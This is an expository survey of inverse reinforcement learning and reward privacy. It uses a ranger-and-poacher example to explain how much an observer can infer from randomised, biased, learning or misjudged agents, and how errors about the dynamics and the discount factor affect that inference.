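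Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on ten simulated drone flights with 28 to 40 states each. An agent willing to accept half of the maximum return could reach the highest possible entropy, 8.89, while one that would accept no loss had a deterministic policy. They also counted how many yes-or-no questions an adversary who knew the policy would need to find out the agent's actions. At an entropy of 8, the adversary needed about nine questions, weighted across all the states. For our ranger, the same count averages 1.3 questions a day at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 5.

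The method hides the agent's next action, as it was designed to do. Chirra and colleagues evaluate it for a different task, protecting the reward function, and prove that it fails.

### The theorem against it

Chirra and colleagues consider an observer who knows the agent's occupancy measure and applies maximum causal entropy IRL. They prove that, for any floor above the return of a uniformly random policy, the recovered reward orders policies the same way as the true reward.

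1. Replace the floor with a price λ on return, so that the agent maximises entropy + λ(return − E_min). Entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure and the constraints are linear. Convex optimisation theory then supplies a price λ* at which this new problem has the same solution as the original one.
2. The term λ*E_min is a constant, so the agent is maximising λ* times its return plus its entropy. This is exactly what a soft-optimal agent does at temperature 1/λ*. Because the floor is above what random behaviour would earn, λ* is positive.
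3. The observer's IRL method returns a reward r̃ whose soft-optimal policy at temperature 1 is the policy the observer saw. The rewards λ*r and r̃ therefore have the same soft-optimal policy.
4. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have the same policy order, and multiplying r by a positive number doesn't change its order. So r̃ ranks all policies as r does.

In the first step, setting a floor on reward is equivalent to setting a temperature. If the ranger asks for at least 1.96 a day, the most random policy that achieves it is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 5, so λ* is 0.2. A poacher who runs maximum entropy IRL with the temperature set to 1 recovers the rewards (0.27, 0.07, −0.33). The differences between them, 0.2 and 0.4, are a fifth of their true size, but the rewards still rank every patrol plan correctly.

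The fourth step rests on a proof by Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that two rewards share a policy order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average. We saw earlier that shaping is the only ambiguity in a soft-optimal agent's state-action reward when the temperature is known. A wrong temperature adds only scaling. The ranger's temperature depends on both the floor and the rewards, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that the observer still gets the right policy order however the temperature depends on the reward.

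### What happens at the maximum

The theorem should exclude the highest possible floor, where the agent gives up no return, but Chirra and colleagues' wording includes it. If the ranger insists on 3 a day, the only acceptable policy is to go to A every day. No finite λ* produces that policy, because a soft-optimal ranger always has some chance of visiting B. Chirra and colleagues themselves note that the policy becomes deterministic as λ goes to infinity. The first step of the proof therefore fails, and the poacher again learns only which site is best. IRL at temperature 1 has the same problem, and would keep lowering its estimates for B and C forever without matching the patrols.

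When the floor is just below the maximum, the theorem still holds but is little use to the poacher. With a floor of 2.99, the ranger goes to B on about 1% of days and to C on about one day in a million. Someone who knew the exact probabilities could still work out that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but the poacher would have to wait about 2,700 years, on average, to see the ranger visit C once.

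The theorem also applies only to the policy with the most entropy. Paruchuri and colleagues assumed that this policy was hard to find because they thought the entropy was neither convex nor concave, so they proposed faster approximations. One of them, CRLP, mixes the optimal policy's occupancy measure with that of a uniformly random policy. A ranger using CRLP to earn 2.64 a day, the same as at temperature 1, would go to A on 82% of days and to B and C on 9% each. B and C get equal shares even though their values differ, so a poacher who knows the method but not the floor learns only that A is best.

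This ranger hides more of the reward but is easier to predict, with an entropy of 0.60 instead of 0.71. An agent's random choices reveal much less about its reward when it spreads them evenly than when it favors better actions.

### Ten demonstrations

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the occupancy measure exactly. Chirra and colleagues therefore also tested an observer who saw only ten demonstrations and used IQ-Learn. The agent randomised with the maximum-entropy method in three kinds of problem: switching between configurations of a computer network, crossing a grid of slippery ice with holes, and randomly generated decision processes.

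In all three, the best policy for the reward the observer recovered earned almost as much true return as the optimal policy, even when the agent had accepted a very low floor on its reward and given up most of it to be unpredictable. The evidence for this is experimental. The theoretical bound for limited data can't explain the result, because it has the number of possible policies in an exponent and so guarantees nothing after ten demonstrations.

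It is evidence about the best policy, though, not the full ranking of policies. When Chirra and colleagues gave an observer the true occupancy measure, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.98 in the random problems, 0.90 on a 5 × 5 ice grid, 0.56 on a 10 × 10 one and only 0.09 in the network problem. The EPIC distance in the network problem was 0.70, about what we would expect from unrelated rewards.

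These numbers are consistent with the theorem, because both measures can show a difference between rewards that rank every policy identically. The IRL program also may not have fully converged. STARC distances would help distinguish these explanations.

### Agents with biases

Agents can fall short of optimal in ways other than soft-optimal noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an observer can learn from such agents if it knows exactly how they fall short. They simulated the agents because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the observer's inferences against it.

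An optimal agent can calculate the value of each state by repeating the *Bellman update*,

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right],$$

until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues got eight kinds of irrational agent by changing one part of this update at a time.

| Bias | What the agent does differently |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replaces the maximum with an average that favours better actions |
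| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to a power n, then rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Feels gains and losses on a logarithmic scale, with a separate weight on losses |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment of an experience instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Uses a lower γ |
| Myopic planning | Looks only h steps ahead |
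| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

The first test used 20 random decision processes with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and updated the probability of each candidate with Bayes' theorem. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so a lower score meant a more accurate inference.

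Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational agent. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the observer learned less. After 30 steps, the most informative agents were a strong optimist, one with the illusion-of-control exponent set to 0.1, and a noisy one with a temperature of 0.1. An exponent of 0.1 is the reverse of an illusion of control, because the agent believes that likely and unlikely outcomes are almost equally probable.

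### Why a bias can be informative

The effect appears in a small grid of slippery ice with a hole, which carries a penalty of 10, and two prizes worth between 0 and 4. In one example, the large prize is worth 4 and the small one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational agent walks around the hole to the large prize in both cases. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the small prize when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so its route reveals the small prize's value.

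In another example, a rational agent standing near the hole backs away from it whichever prize is larger, so this move doesn't reveal which one is. An optimist reveals it by taking the risk and heading straight for the larger prize. Noise can also reveal how large the prizes are, because a noisy agent makes fewer mistakes when both are worth 4 than when both are worth 1.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. There were four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, so the observer could learn at most two bits. The next table shows how much the observer learned from drivers who planned different numbers of steps ahead. The last column comes from a second IRL method, which estimated the reward weights directly.

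| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained (bits) | Similarity of estimated and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four rewards. The short-sighted drivers did too, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to overtake. The similarities in the last column overstate how well an observer could infer the reward, because the researchers started the second method's search from the true weights.

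In general, the size of the leak depends on the mutual information between the reward and the policy, which is high when different rewards lead to different policies. A rational agent doesn't guarantee high mutual information, because many rewards can have the same best policy.

A deterministic agent can also reveal only a limited amount about its reward, because its actions can't distinguish more rewards than it has policies. With |A| actions and |S| states, the limit is |S| log₂ |A| bits. A deterministic ranger with one state and three sites can reveal at most 1.58 bits, however long the poacher watches. A randomised policy has no such limit, because a probability can take infinitely many values.

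Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between what optimal and soft-optimal agents reveal can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a ranger has two sites, one worth nothing and the other worth some positive whole number. An optimal ranger always goes to the valuable site and reveals nothing about the number. A soft-optimal ranger at temperature 1 goes there on 73% of days if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. Each value gives a different percentage, so the policy reveals the number exactly. The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy. A poacher who had seen only a few days of patrols would struggle to tell 95% from 98%, the figure for a site worth 4.

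### The cost of using the wrong model

All these gains depend on premise (b). Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer that assumed every agent was noisy but otherwise rational, as most IRL methods do. This observer often did much worse than one with the right model, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities.

In the ice grid, for example, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead takes the nearby prize because it doesn't notice the distant one. An observer who thinks the agent considered both will conclude that the nearby prize is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

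In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did better than one who assumed simple noise. An observer who assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness also did better than with the noise model, whether it mistook planning a fixed number of steps ahead for a low discount factor or the other way round. So a biased agent shouldn't count on its bias to keep its reward private if an observer can reasonably guess what the bias is.

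### Agents that are still learning

The agents so far have all settled on a policy. An agent that is still learning changes its policy, and those changes are also evidence about its reward. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob watching Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak their language and nobody tells him the rules, but he can see which moves Alice gives up and which she starts to prefer.

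Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner improves in a particular way. It works out the Q-values of its current policy π₁, including future entropy bonuses, and then switches to the policy π₂ that is soft-optimal for those Q-values. This means that Q(s,a) equals τ log π₂(a|s) plus some function of the state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state under π₁ gives a reward that explains the change:

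$$\bar r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+\tau\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the learner changed its behaviour in the next state s′, as the average of log(π₁/π₂) over the actions π₁ would choose. Jacq and colleagues prove that this reward equals the true one up to potential shaping, so a single improvement is enough to reveal how the true reward ranks policies.

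We can try this on the ranger with two sites, X and Y, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. At first, the ranger is equally likely to stay or move. After one improvement, the ranger moves to Y on 15% of days at X and stays on 96% of days at Y. A fully trained ranger would move on 44% of days at X and stay on 99% of days at Y. The table compares what two poachers would infer, with the reward for staying at X set to zero. One uses the policies from before and after the improvement, while the other sees only the later policy and assumes the ranger has finished learning.

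| Action | True reward | From both policies | From the second policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from X to Y | −4 | −1.18 | −1.75 |
| Stay at Y | 1 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Move from Y to X | 0 | −3.13 | −3.13 |
| **Best action at X** | Move to Y | Move to Y | Stay at X |

The rewards in the third column are the true rewards after shaping with a potential of 3.13 at Y, so they rank all policies correctly. The second poacher mistakes the ranger's inexperience for a preference and thinks Y is not worth the trip.

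In a simulated grid, Jacq and colleagues let a learner with a random policy make one such improvement, which raised its score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward that an observer recovered from those two policies scored 5.68, the highest score possible, even though the learner still did the task badly.

That observer knew both policies exactly and knew how the learner worked. In a harder test, the observer saw 1,000 actions after each update and assumed the wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3. It also assumed the same improvement rule for every learner, although only the first learner in the table used it.

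| How the agent learned | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners. Its average was slightly lower than Q-learning's, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

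### Reading the direction of each step

Real learners don't always improve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) presents a method designed to tolerate their mistakes. It assumes that the learner changes its policy's parameters in the direction that would increase its return fastest, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this direction is the same weighted sum of the directions the learner would take if each feature were its only reward. The observer can calculate those directions and find the weights by ordinary least squares.

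Suppose our original ranger keeps a score for each site, starting at zero, and chooses sites with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient for each score is the probability of visiting that site times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With rewards of (3, 2, 0), the gradient is (0.44, 0.11, −0.56). After one step of size 1, the ranger visits A, B and C on 48%, 34% and 18% of days. The changes in score differ by 0.33 between A and B and by 0.67 between B and C, which is again a ratio of 1 to 2.

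If this ranger keeps learning, the patrols will approach "always go to A". The final policy reveals only the best site, but a poacher who saw the first step already knows the whole policy order. An agent that ends up optimal can therefore leak much more while it is learning than afterwards. A learning agent also visits places that an expert avoids. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, whose mistakes show an observer which situations are dangerous.

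In the more realistic version of Ramponi and colleagues' method, the observer sees only trajectories. It first estimates the learner's policy at each stage by imitating it, then alternates between estimating the learner's step sizes and the reward weights. Doubling the reward and halving the steps would produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't determine the reward's scale without knowing the step sizes. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error in the weights shrinks as the observer collects more trajectories from each policy. Watching more updates helps less, because part of their error bound doesn't depend on the number of updates.

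The method stops working when the learner becomes optimal. The gradient is then zero, and there are no more steps to explain.

A later paper, *Multiagent Learning from Learners*, adapts Jacq and colleagues' method to several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent recovers the others' rewards while improving its own policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies an observer who sees all of a gradient learner's states and actions but not its policy's parameters. The observer has to know the learning rate, which must be small.

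### Learners that reveal little

An agent that is still learning doesn't have to leak more than one that has finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies "no-regret" learners. A learner's regret is the total reward it has missed by not taking the best action from the start, and the paper assumes only that the average regret per step approaches zero.

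Low regret alone provably guarantees the observer nothing beyond the best action. A ranger who happens to choose site A on the first day and never tries another has no regret whether the three sites' rewards are (1, 0, 0) or all equal. No method can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks. Finding the best action is easy, however, because an observer who always copies the learner's previous action has total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's when rewards are between 0 and 1.

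This is a worst case over all no-regret learners, so a particular learner, such as one that follows the gradient, may still reveal every difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can do much better when the learner is soft-optimal for its current estimates and those estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer only has to treat the visit frequencies so far as the learner's policy and compute log-ratios from them. If the learner's average error falls in proportion to one over the square root of time, the observer's falls almost as fast, provided no action becomes too rare. Most of the remaining error in their bound comes from the observer's uncertainty about the learner's policy, not from the learner's uncertainty about its own reward.

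## When the observer misjudges how the agent chooses

Without premise (b), an observer has two unknowns, the agent's reward function and its decision rule, and sees only the behaviour they produce together. A ranger who goes to A every day could be

- maximising the rewards (3, 2, 0);
- minimising the rewards (−3, −2, 0), by always going to the worst site; or
- following a habit, with no reward at all.

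In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no policy rules out any reward function if the observer knows nothing about the agent's decision rule. They treat the decision rule as a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. A poacher who knows the patrols exactly but nothing about the ranger's decision rule therefore can't rule out any reward function, including one that puts all the animals at C.

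Watching the agent under a second set of conditions doesn't help here, though it often makes potential shaping less of a problem. If a flood closes A and the ranger goes to B, a minimiser of (−3, −2, 0) would have done the same, and so would a ranger who habitually visits B when A is closed.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of the patrols given a reward function R is

$$P(\text{patrols}\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\text{patrols}\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

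where p runs over the possible planners. The poacher can't calculate this without first deciding how likely each planner is. Say the poacher considers (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0) equally likely, and is 90% sure that the ranger is a maximiser and not a minimiser. A visit to A then raises the probability of (3, 2, 0) to 90%. A thousand more visits to A leave it at 90%, because both explanations predict them equally well. The poacher can never be surer of the reward than of the rule.

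### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit the evidence, people often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They argue that preferring the simplest pair fails for three reasons.

1. Any correct pair of planner and reward function also gives us the policy, since a program only has to apply one to the other. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
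2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a useless explanation. One is a planner that always returns this policy, with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that takes whatever earns most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does. These explanations are about as simple as any can be.
3. The right explanation is probably more complicated, because it contains facts that the behaviour doesn't settle.

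The ranger example illustrates all three. "Always go to A" is very short, while the true explanation also has to specify the rewards 3, 2 and 0. An observer can't even use simplicity to determine the sign of the reward, because changing "maximise" to "minimise" and reversing the sign of every reward barely changes the explanation's length.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to separate preference from bias in each price. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

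Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a habit is as quick to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the useless explanations above, but not those in which the agent acts from habit in some states and pursues reward in the rest.

The argument is weaker when the agent really does plan. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may be "whatever move a search for checkmate selects". An observer could call that a habit and set the reward to zero, and the explanation would be just as simple. But an observer who had found this description would already know what the program was built to do.

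### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent could settle which reward function it has. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her call is consistent with either of these exactly opposite reward functions.

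If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and human brains have no named variables.

Observers can also make assumptions about the agent. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

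Even a modest assumption about the reward can rule out many explanations of an agent's choices. Suppose the poacher lays false tracks that suggest two more animals at B, and the ranger switches from A to B. If each animal adds 1 to the reward, a maximiser of (3, 2, 0) now expects (3, 4, 0) and should switch, while a minimiser of (−3, −2, 0) expects (−3, 0, 0) and should stay at A. The poacher can therefore reject the minimiser, but only by assuming that animals raise the reward. If each animal lowered it by 1, the minimiser would expect (−3, −4, 0) and switch too.

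When the agent is a machine, the observer often knows a lot about its design. A trained policy that has stopped learning acts out of habit, because it no longer needs the reward that shaped it. An observer who knows that its designers trained it to maximise some reward can still ask which reward would have produced this policy. The sign of the objective is rarely a problem either. Engineers often write an objective as a loss to be minimised, and minimising (−3, −2, 0) is the same task as maximising (3, 2, 0).

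The poacher can predict the next patrol from visit counts alone, without separating the ranger's reward from the rule. Separating them matters when the poacher wants to know how many animals a site has, or what the ranger will do in an unfamiliar situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the second question by examining which actions remain possible after the environment changes, given that the observer is unsure about the agent's whole model of the world and not only its reward.

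### Small mistakes about the rule

Most observers know roughly how the agent chooses but may have some details wrong. Another ranger example shows why some details matter more than others. From camp, the ranger can go straight home, which earns 0, or go by way of a lookout. The leg up to the lookout earns −1, and the leg from there to home earns 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so a soft-optimal ranger at temperature 1 takes it on 69% of days.

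The poacher knows this percentage and that going straight home earns 0, but doesn't know the rewards for the two legs. Many pairs of rewards fit these facts. For each assumption the poacher might make, the table gives one pair with small numbers and one with large numbers. The last column shows what the detour would be worth with those rewards at the ranger's real discount factor.

| Poacher's assumption | First leg | Second leg | Value of detour |
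|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 90.8 | −100 | 0.8 |
| Temperature 2 instead of 1 | −0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Temperature 2 instead of 1 | 91.6 | −100 | 1.6 |
| Discount factor 0.89 instead of 0.9 | −0.98 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Discount factor 0.89 instead of 0.9 | 89.8 | −100 | −0.2 |

Assuming the wrong temperature doubles the inferred value of the detour but never changes which route is better. Assuming the wrong discount factor causes almost no error in the fifth row but reverses the ranking in the sixth. All six rows fit the ranger's behaviour perfectly, so the poacher can't detect the mistake from the fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a reward computed from the wrong decision rule is still well defined but need not be the agent's.

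Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong if the agent's actions affect where it goes. They measure the difference between the inferred and true rewards with a STARC distance, scaled so that rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart. No method that assumes the wrong discount factor can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about what we would expect between two unrelated rewards.

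The cause is potential shaping. Adding 0.89x to the first leg's reward and subtracting x from the second's makes no difference to an agent with a discount factor of 0.89. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the same change shifts the value of the detour by −0.01x, and x can be as large as we like.

This is a worst case. An IRL method that penalises large rewards would probably return something like the fifth row, so an owner shouldn't count on the sixth. Outside knowledge can also remove the problem. In their earlier paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition in the environment earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong value may do no harm.

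Assuming the wrong temperature is much safer because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far the agent falls short of soft-optimality at the temperature the observer assumes. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error gives a bound four times as high as a 10% error.

### Mistakes about the dynamics

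Errors about the dynamics can be as damaging as errors about the discount factor. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent that heads right on a grid moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time, and earns 1 in each case. An observer who thinks the agent never slips will infer that moving straight right earns 1. Since this observer believes diagonal moves never happen, they could assign those moves any reward, such as −2. The average reward for heading right under the real dynamics would then be (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1, when the true average is 1.

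Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the dynamics, however small, can cause this kind of problem, because the observer can always make up for a smaller error with larger rewards. This is again the worst case over all the rewards that fit.

### Optimal or noisy?

The observer can also be wrong about the type of decision rule. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes a soft-optimal agent can still recover the whole policy order if the assumed temperature is wrong, but not if any other part of the assumed decision rule is wrong.

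An observer who wants only the set of optimal policies can tolerate much larger errors about how the agent chooses. Here the theorem applies to the noise model from Bayesian IRL, in which the agent's Q-values assume that its later choices will be optimal. An observer using this model will find the right set for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. For example, a ranger who visits A, B and C on 50%, 20% and 30% of days isn't soft-optimal for the rewards (3, 2, 0). A poacher who assumes the ranger is soft-optimal will wrongly rank C above B, but will still identify the best site.

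An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal can't explain any action as a mistake. A poacher who makes this assumption about the soft-optimal ranger sees visits to all three sites and has to conclude that they are equally good. The opposite mistake is much less serious. If the ranger always goes to A and the poacher assumes some noise, the poacher will correctly infer that A is best, although the estimates for B and C will be meaningless. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because a noisy agent takes every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing actions as merely rare. An observer who is unsure whether an agent is optimal should therefore assume some noise.

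Chan and colleagues showed in experiments with biased agents that an observer can't safely assume every agent chooses the best action apart from random errors. A short-sighted agent, for instance, may choose a worse action more often than the best one.

### Agents that change their minds

An agent with an ordinary discount factor keeps the same preference between two future plans as time passes, but people often change theirs. Behavioural scientists commonly model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward t steps ahead by 1 + kt, where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone thinking of joining a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits of exercise and 0 for going home.

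If k is 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. There are three reasonable ways to act on these preferences.

| Type of agent | What it does | What an observer who assumes an optimal agent with ordinary discounting would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to its first plan | Joins and exercises | The plan is worthwhile |
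| Naive: makes a new plan at each step | Joins, then goes home | Joining is worth at least 0 |
| Sophisticated: anticipates its change of mind | Goes home at once | The plan is not worthwhile |

All three have the same reward function. The observer is clearly wrong about the naive agent, because joining really earns −1.

If the observer knows how the agent discounts and which type it is, these inconsistencies do little to hide its reward. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents reveal the reward up to a counterpart of potential shaping, much as an ordinary soft-optimal agent does. But the observer generally can't work out what would be best for someone with the same reward and an ordinary discount factor. This matters much more to an observer who wants to help the gym member act more consistently than to one who only wants to predict what the member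 will do next.

### Learning the rule and the reward together

An observer who doesn't know the decision rule can try to infer it along with the reward. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem if the observer considers only a limited family of rules. For example, researchers have estimated people's preferences together with how steeply they discount the future or how far ahead they plan.

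We can see how this works with the soft-optimal ranger at sites X and Y. Suppose the poacher knows that the temperature is 1, that staying at X and moving back from Y earn nothing, and that moving from X to Y earns −4. The discount factor and the reward for staying at Y are unknown. The ranger moves to Y on 44.5% of days at X and leaves Y on 0.83% of days there. These two percentages give two equations in the two unknowns, and eliminating the reward leaves

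$$\gamma=\frac{4+\log\dfrac{\pi(\text{move}\mid X)}{\pi(\text{stay}\mid X)}}{\log\dfrac{\pi(\text{stay}\mid X)}{\pi(\text{move}\mid Y)}}=\frac{3.78}{4.20}=0.90.$$

The estimated reward for staying at Y is then 1, which is correct. But this requires precise data. If the poacher rounded 0.83% up to 1%, the estimated discount factor would be 0.94.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways to get the extra information. Restrictions on the reward can reveal the discount factor, as they did here, and watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the reward and the discount factor. A known reward can also help reveal the agent's beliefs. For instance, a tennis player presumably gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so an observer can infer something about the player's beliefs from the choice of serve.

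Other methods let the decision rule vary by situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes a person has one reward function but plans further ahead in some states than in others. It models each decision as a mixture of policies with different planning horizons, with weights that depend on the state. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead infers which parts of a scene a person tends to overlook. Standard IRL assumes the agent plans with the true dynamics, so it can mistake an overlooked obstacle for one the person doesn't mind hitting.

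More ambitiously, an observer can learn the decision rule from data instead of choosing a family of rules in advance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the rule and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between behaviour and reward from data. To do this, a poacher would have to find other rangers whose rewards are already known and who choose in the same way as the one being watched.

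### Relying on a secret rule

An owner could try to protect a reward by keeping the decision rule secret, but how well this works depends on which part of the rule the owner hides. Hiding the temperature conceals only the scale of the reward, so the poacher still learns which site is best. Hiding the discount factor can conceal more. Skalse and Abate note that designers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a policy.

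But the observer doesn't need to know the exact rule. The poacher can repeat the inference with every plausible temperature, discount factor and type of noise. If A comes out best every time, the poacher has learned the best site without learning the rule. The leak argument therefore still holds if premise (b) is weakened to say only that all the plausible rules lead to the same answer.

For many artificial agents, only a few decision rules are plausible. If the owner used a published training method, the agent probably maximises discounted reward, perhaps with an entropy bonus, and the observer can start with the method's recommended settings. An unusual rule would be harder to guess, but it may also earn the agent less reward.

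Secrecy of this kind can also fail retroactively. A poacher who has kept years of patrol records can reanalyse them once someone reveals how the ranger chooses. Changing the rule afterwards would protect only future patrols, and only if the reward changed too.

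## What the observer must know and see

Premise (c) of the leak argument is that the observer knows the dynamics and sees enough of the agent's behaviour. Many observers have to learn the dynamics as they watch, and some see where the agent goes but not what it was trying to do.

### When the observer doesn't know the dynamics

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes an expert who advises a traveller at a junction. One path leads to a treasure and another to a carrot. The expert prefers the treasure but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. An observer who knows nothing about the paths will conclude that the expert prefers the carrot.

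An attacker who studies the network's controller can make the same mistake. As before, the controller always resets a breached machine at once, and the attacker knows that a reset earns −10 and a normal machine 10 a step, but not w, the reward for leaving a machine breached. We saw that w is at most 8 if resets always work. If they work with probability p, a breached machine has the value

$$V=\frac{90p-10}{0.1+0.9p},$$

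and resetting is at least as good as waiting one more step only if w is at most 0.1V. That limit is 6.4 if half of all resets work and 2.9 if one in five does. An attacker who wrongly believes the last figure will rule out the true value of w, which is 6.

The attacker can estimate p by counting successful resets, and 100 resets are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points (two standard errors). But the attacker can't learn what happens to a breached machine that nobody resets, because this controller never leaves one alone. The upper limit on w is 8 if the machine would stay breached, but −10 if it would repair itself, because waiting would then be worth w + 90 and resetting only 80.

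Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that this problem is general. If the observer has only a log of a deterministic agent's behaviour, the rewards that are certain to fit are those that fit under all dynamics consistent with the log. In every state the agent visits, all of these rewards give the agent's own action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action. The network's true reward is not among them, because the controller gives up 16 points now for later rewards. An observer with only this log can't be sure that the agent ever makes such a trade.

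Lazzati and colleagues therefore suggest computing two sets of rewards: those that fit under all the dynamics consistent with the data, and those that fit under at least one. Here, the first set is w ≤ −10 and the second is w ≤ 8. Records of a different controller that sometimes waits would bring the two sets closer together. A soft-optimal agent supplies such records itself because it tries every action now and then, so the observer sees where each one leads.

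### How much data the dynamics require

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the cost of learning the dynamics separately from the cost of learning the policy. In their main result, the observer already knows the policy and can ask a simulator where any action leads from any state. The observer has to find the whole set of rewards between −1 and 1 that fit the policy, with an error of at most ε. For the hardest problems with S states, A actions and H steps, any method needs on the order of

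$$\frac{H^{2}SA}{\epsilon^{2}}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\right)$$

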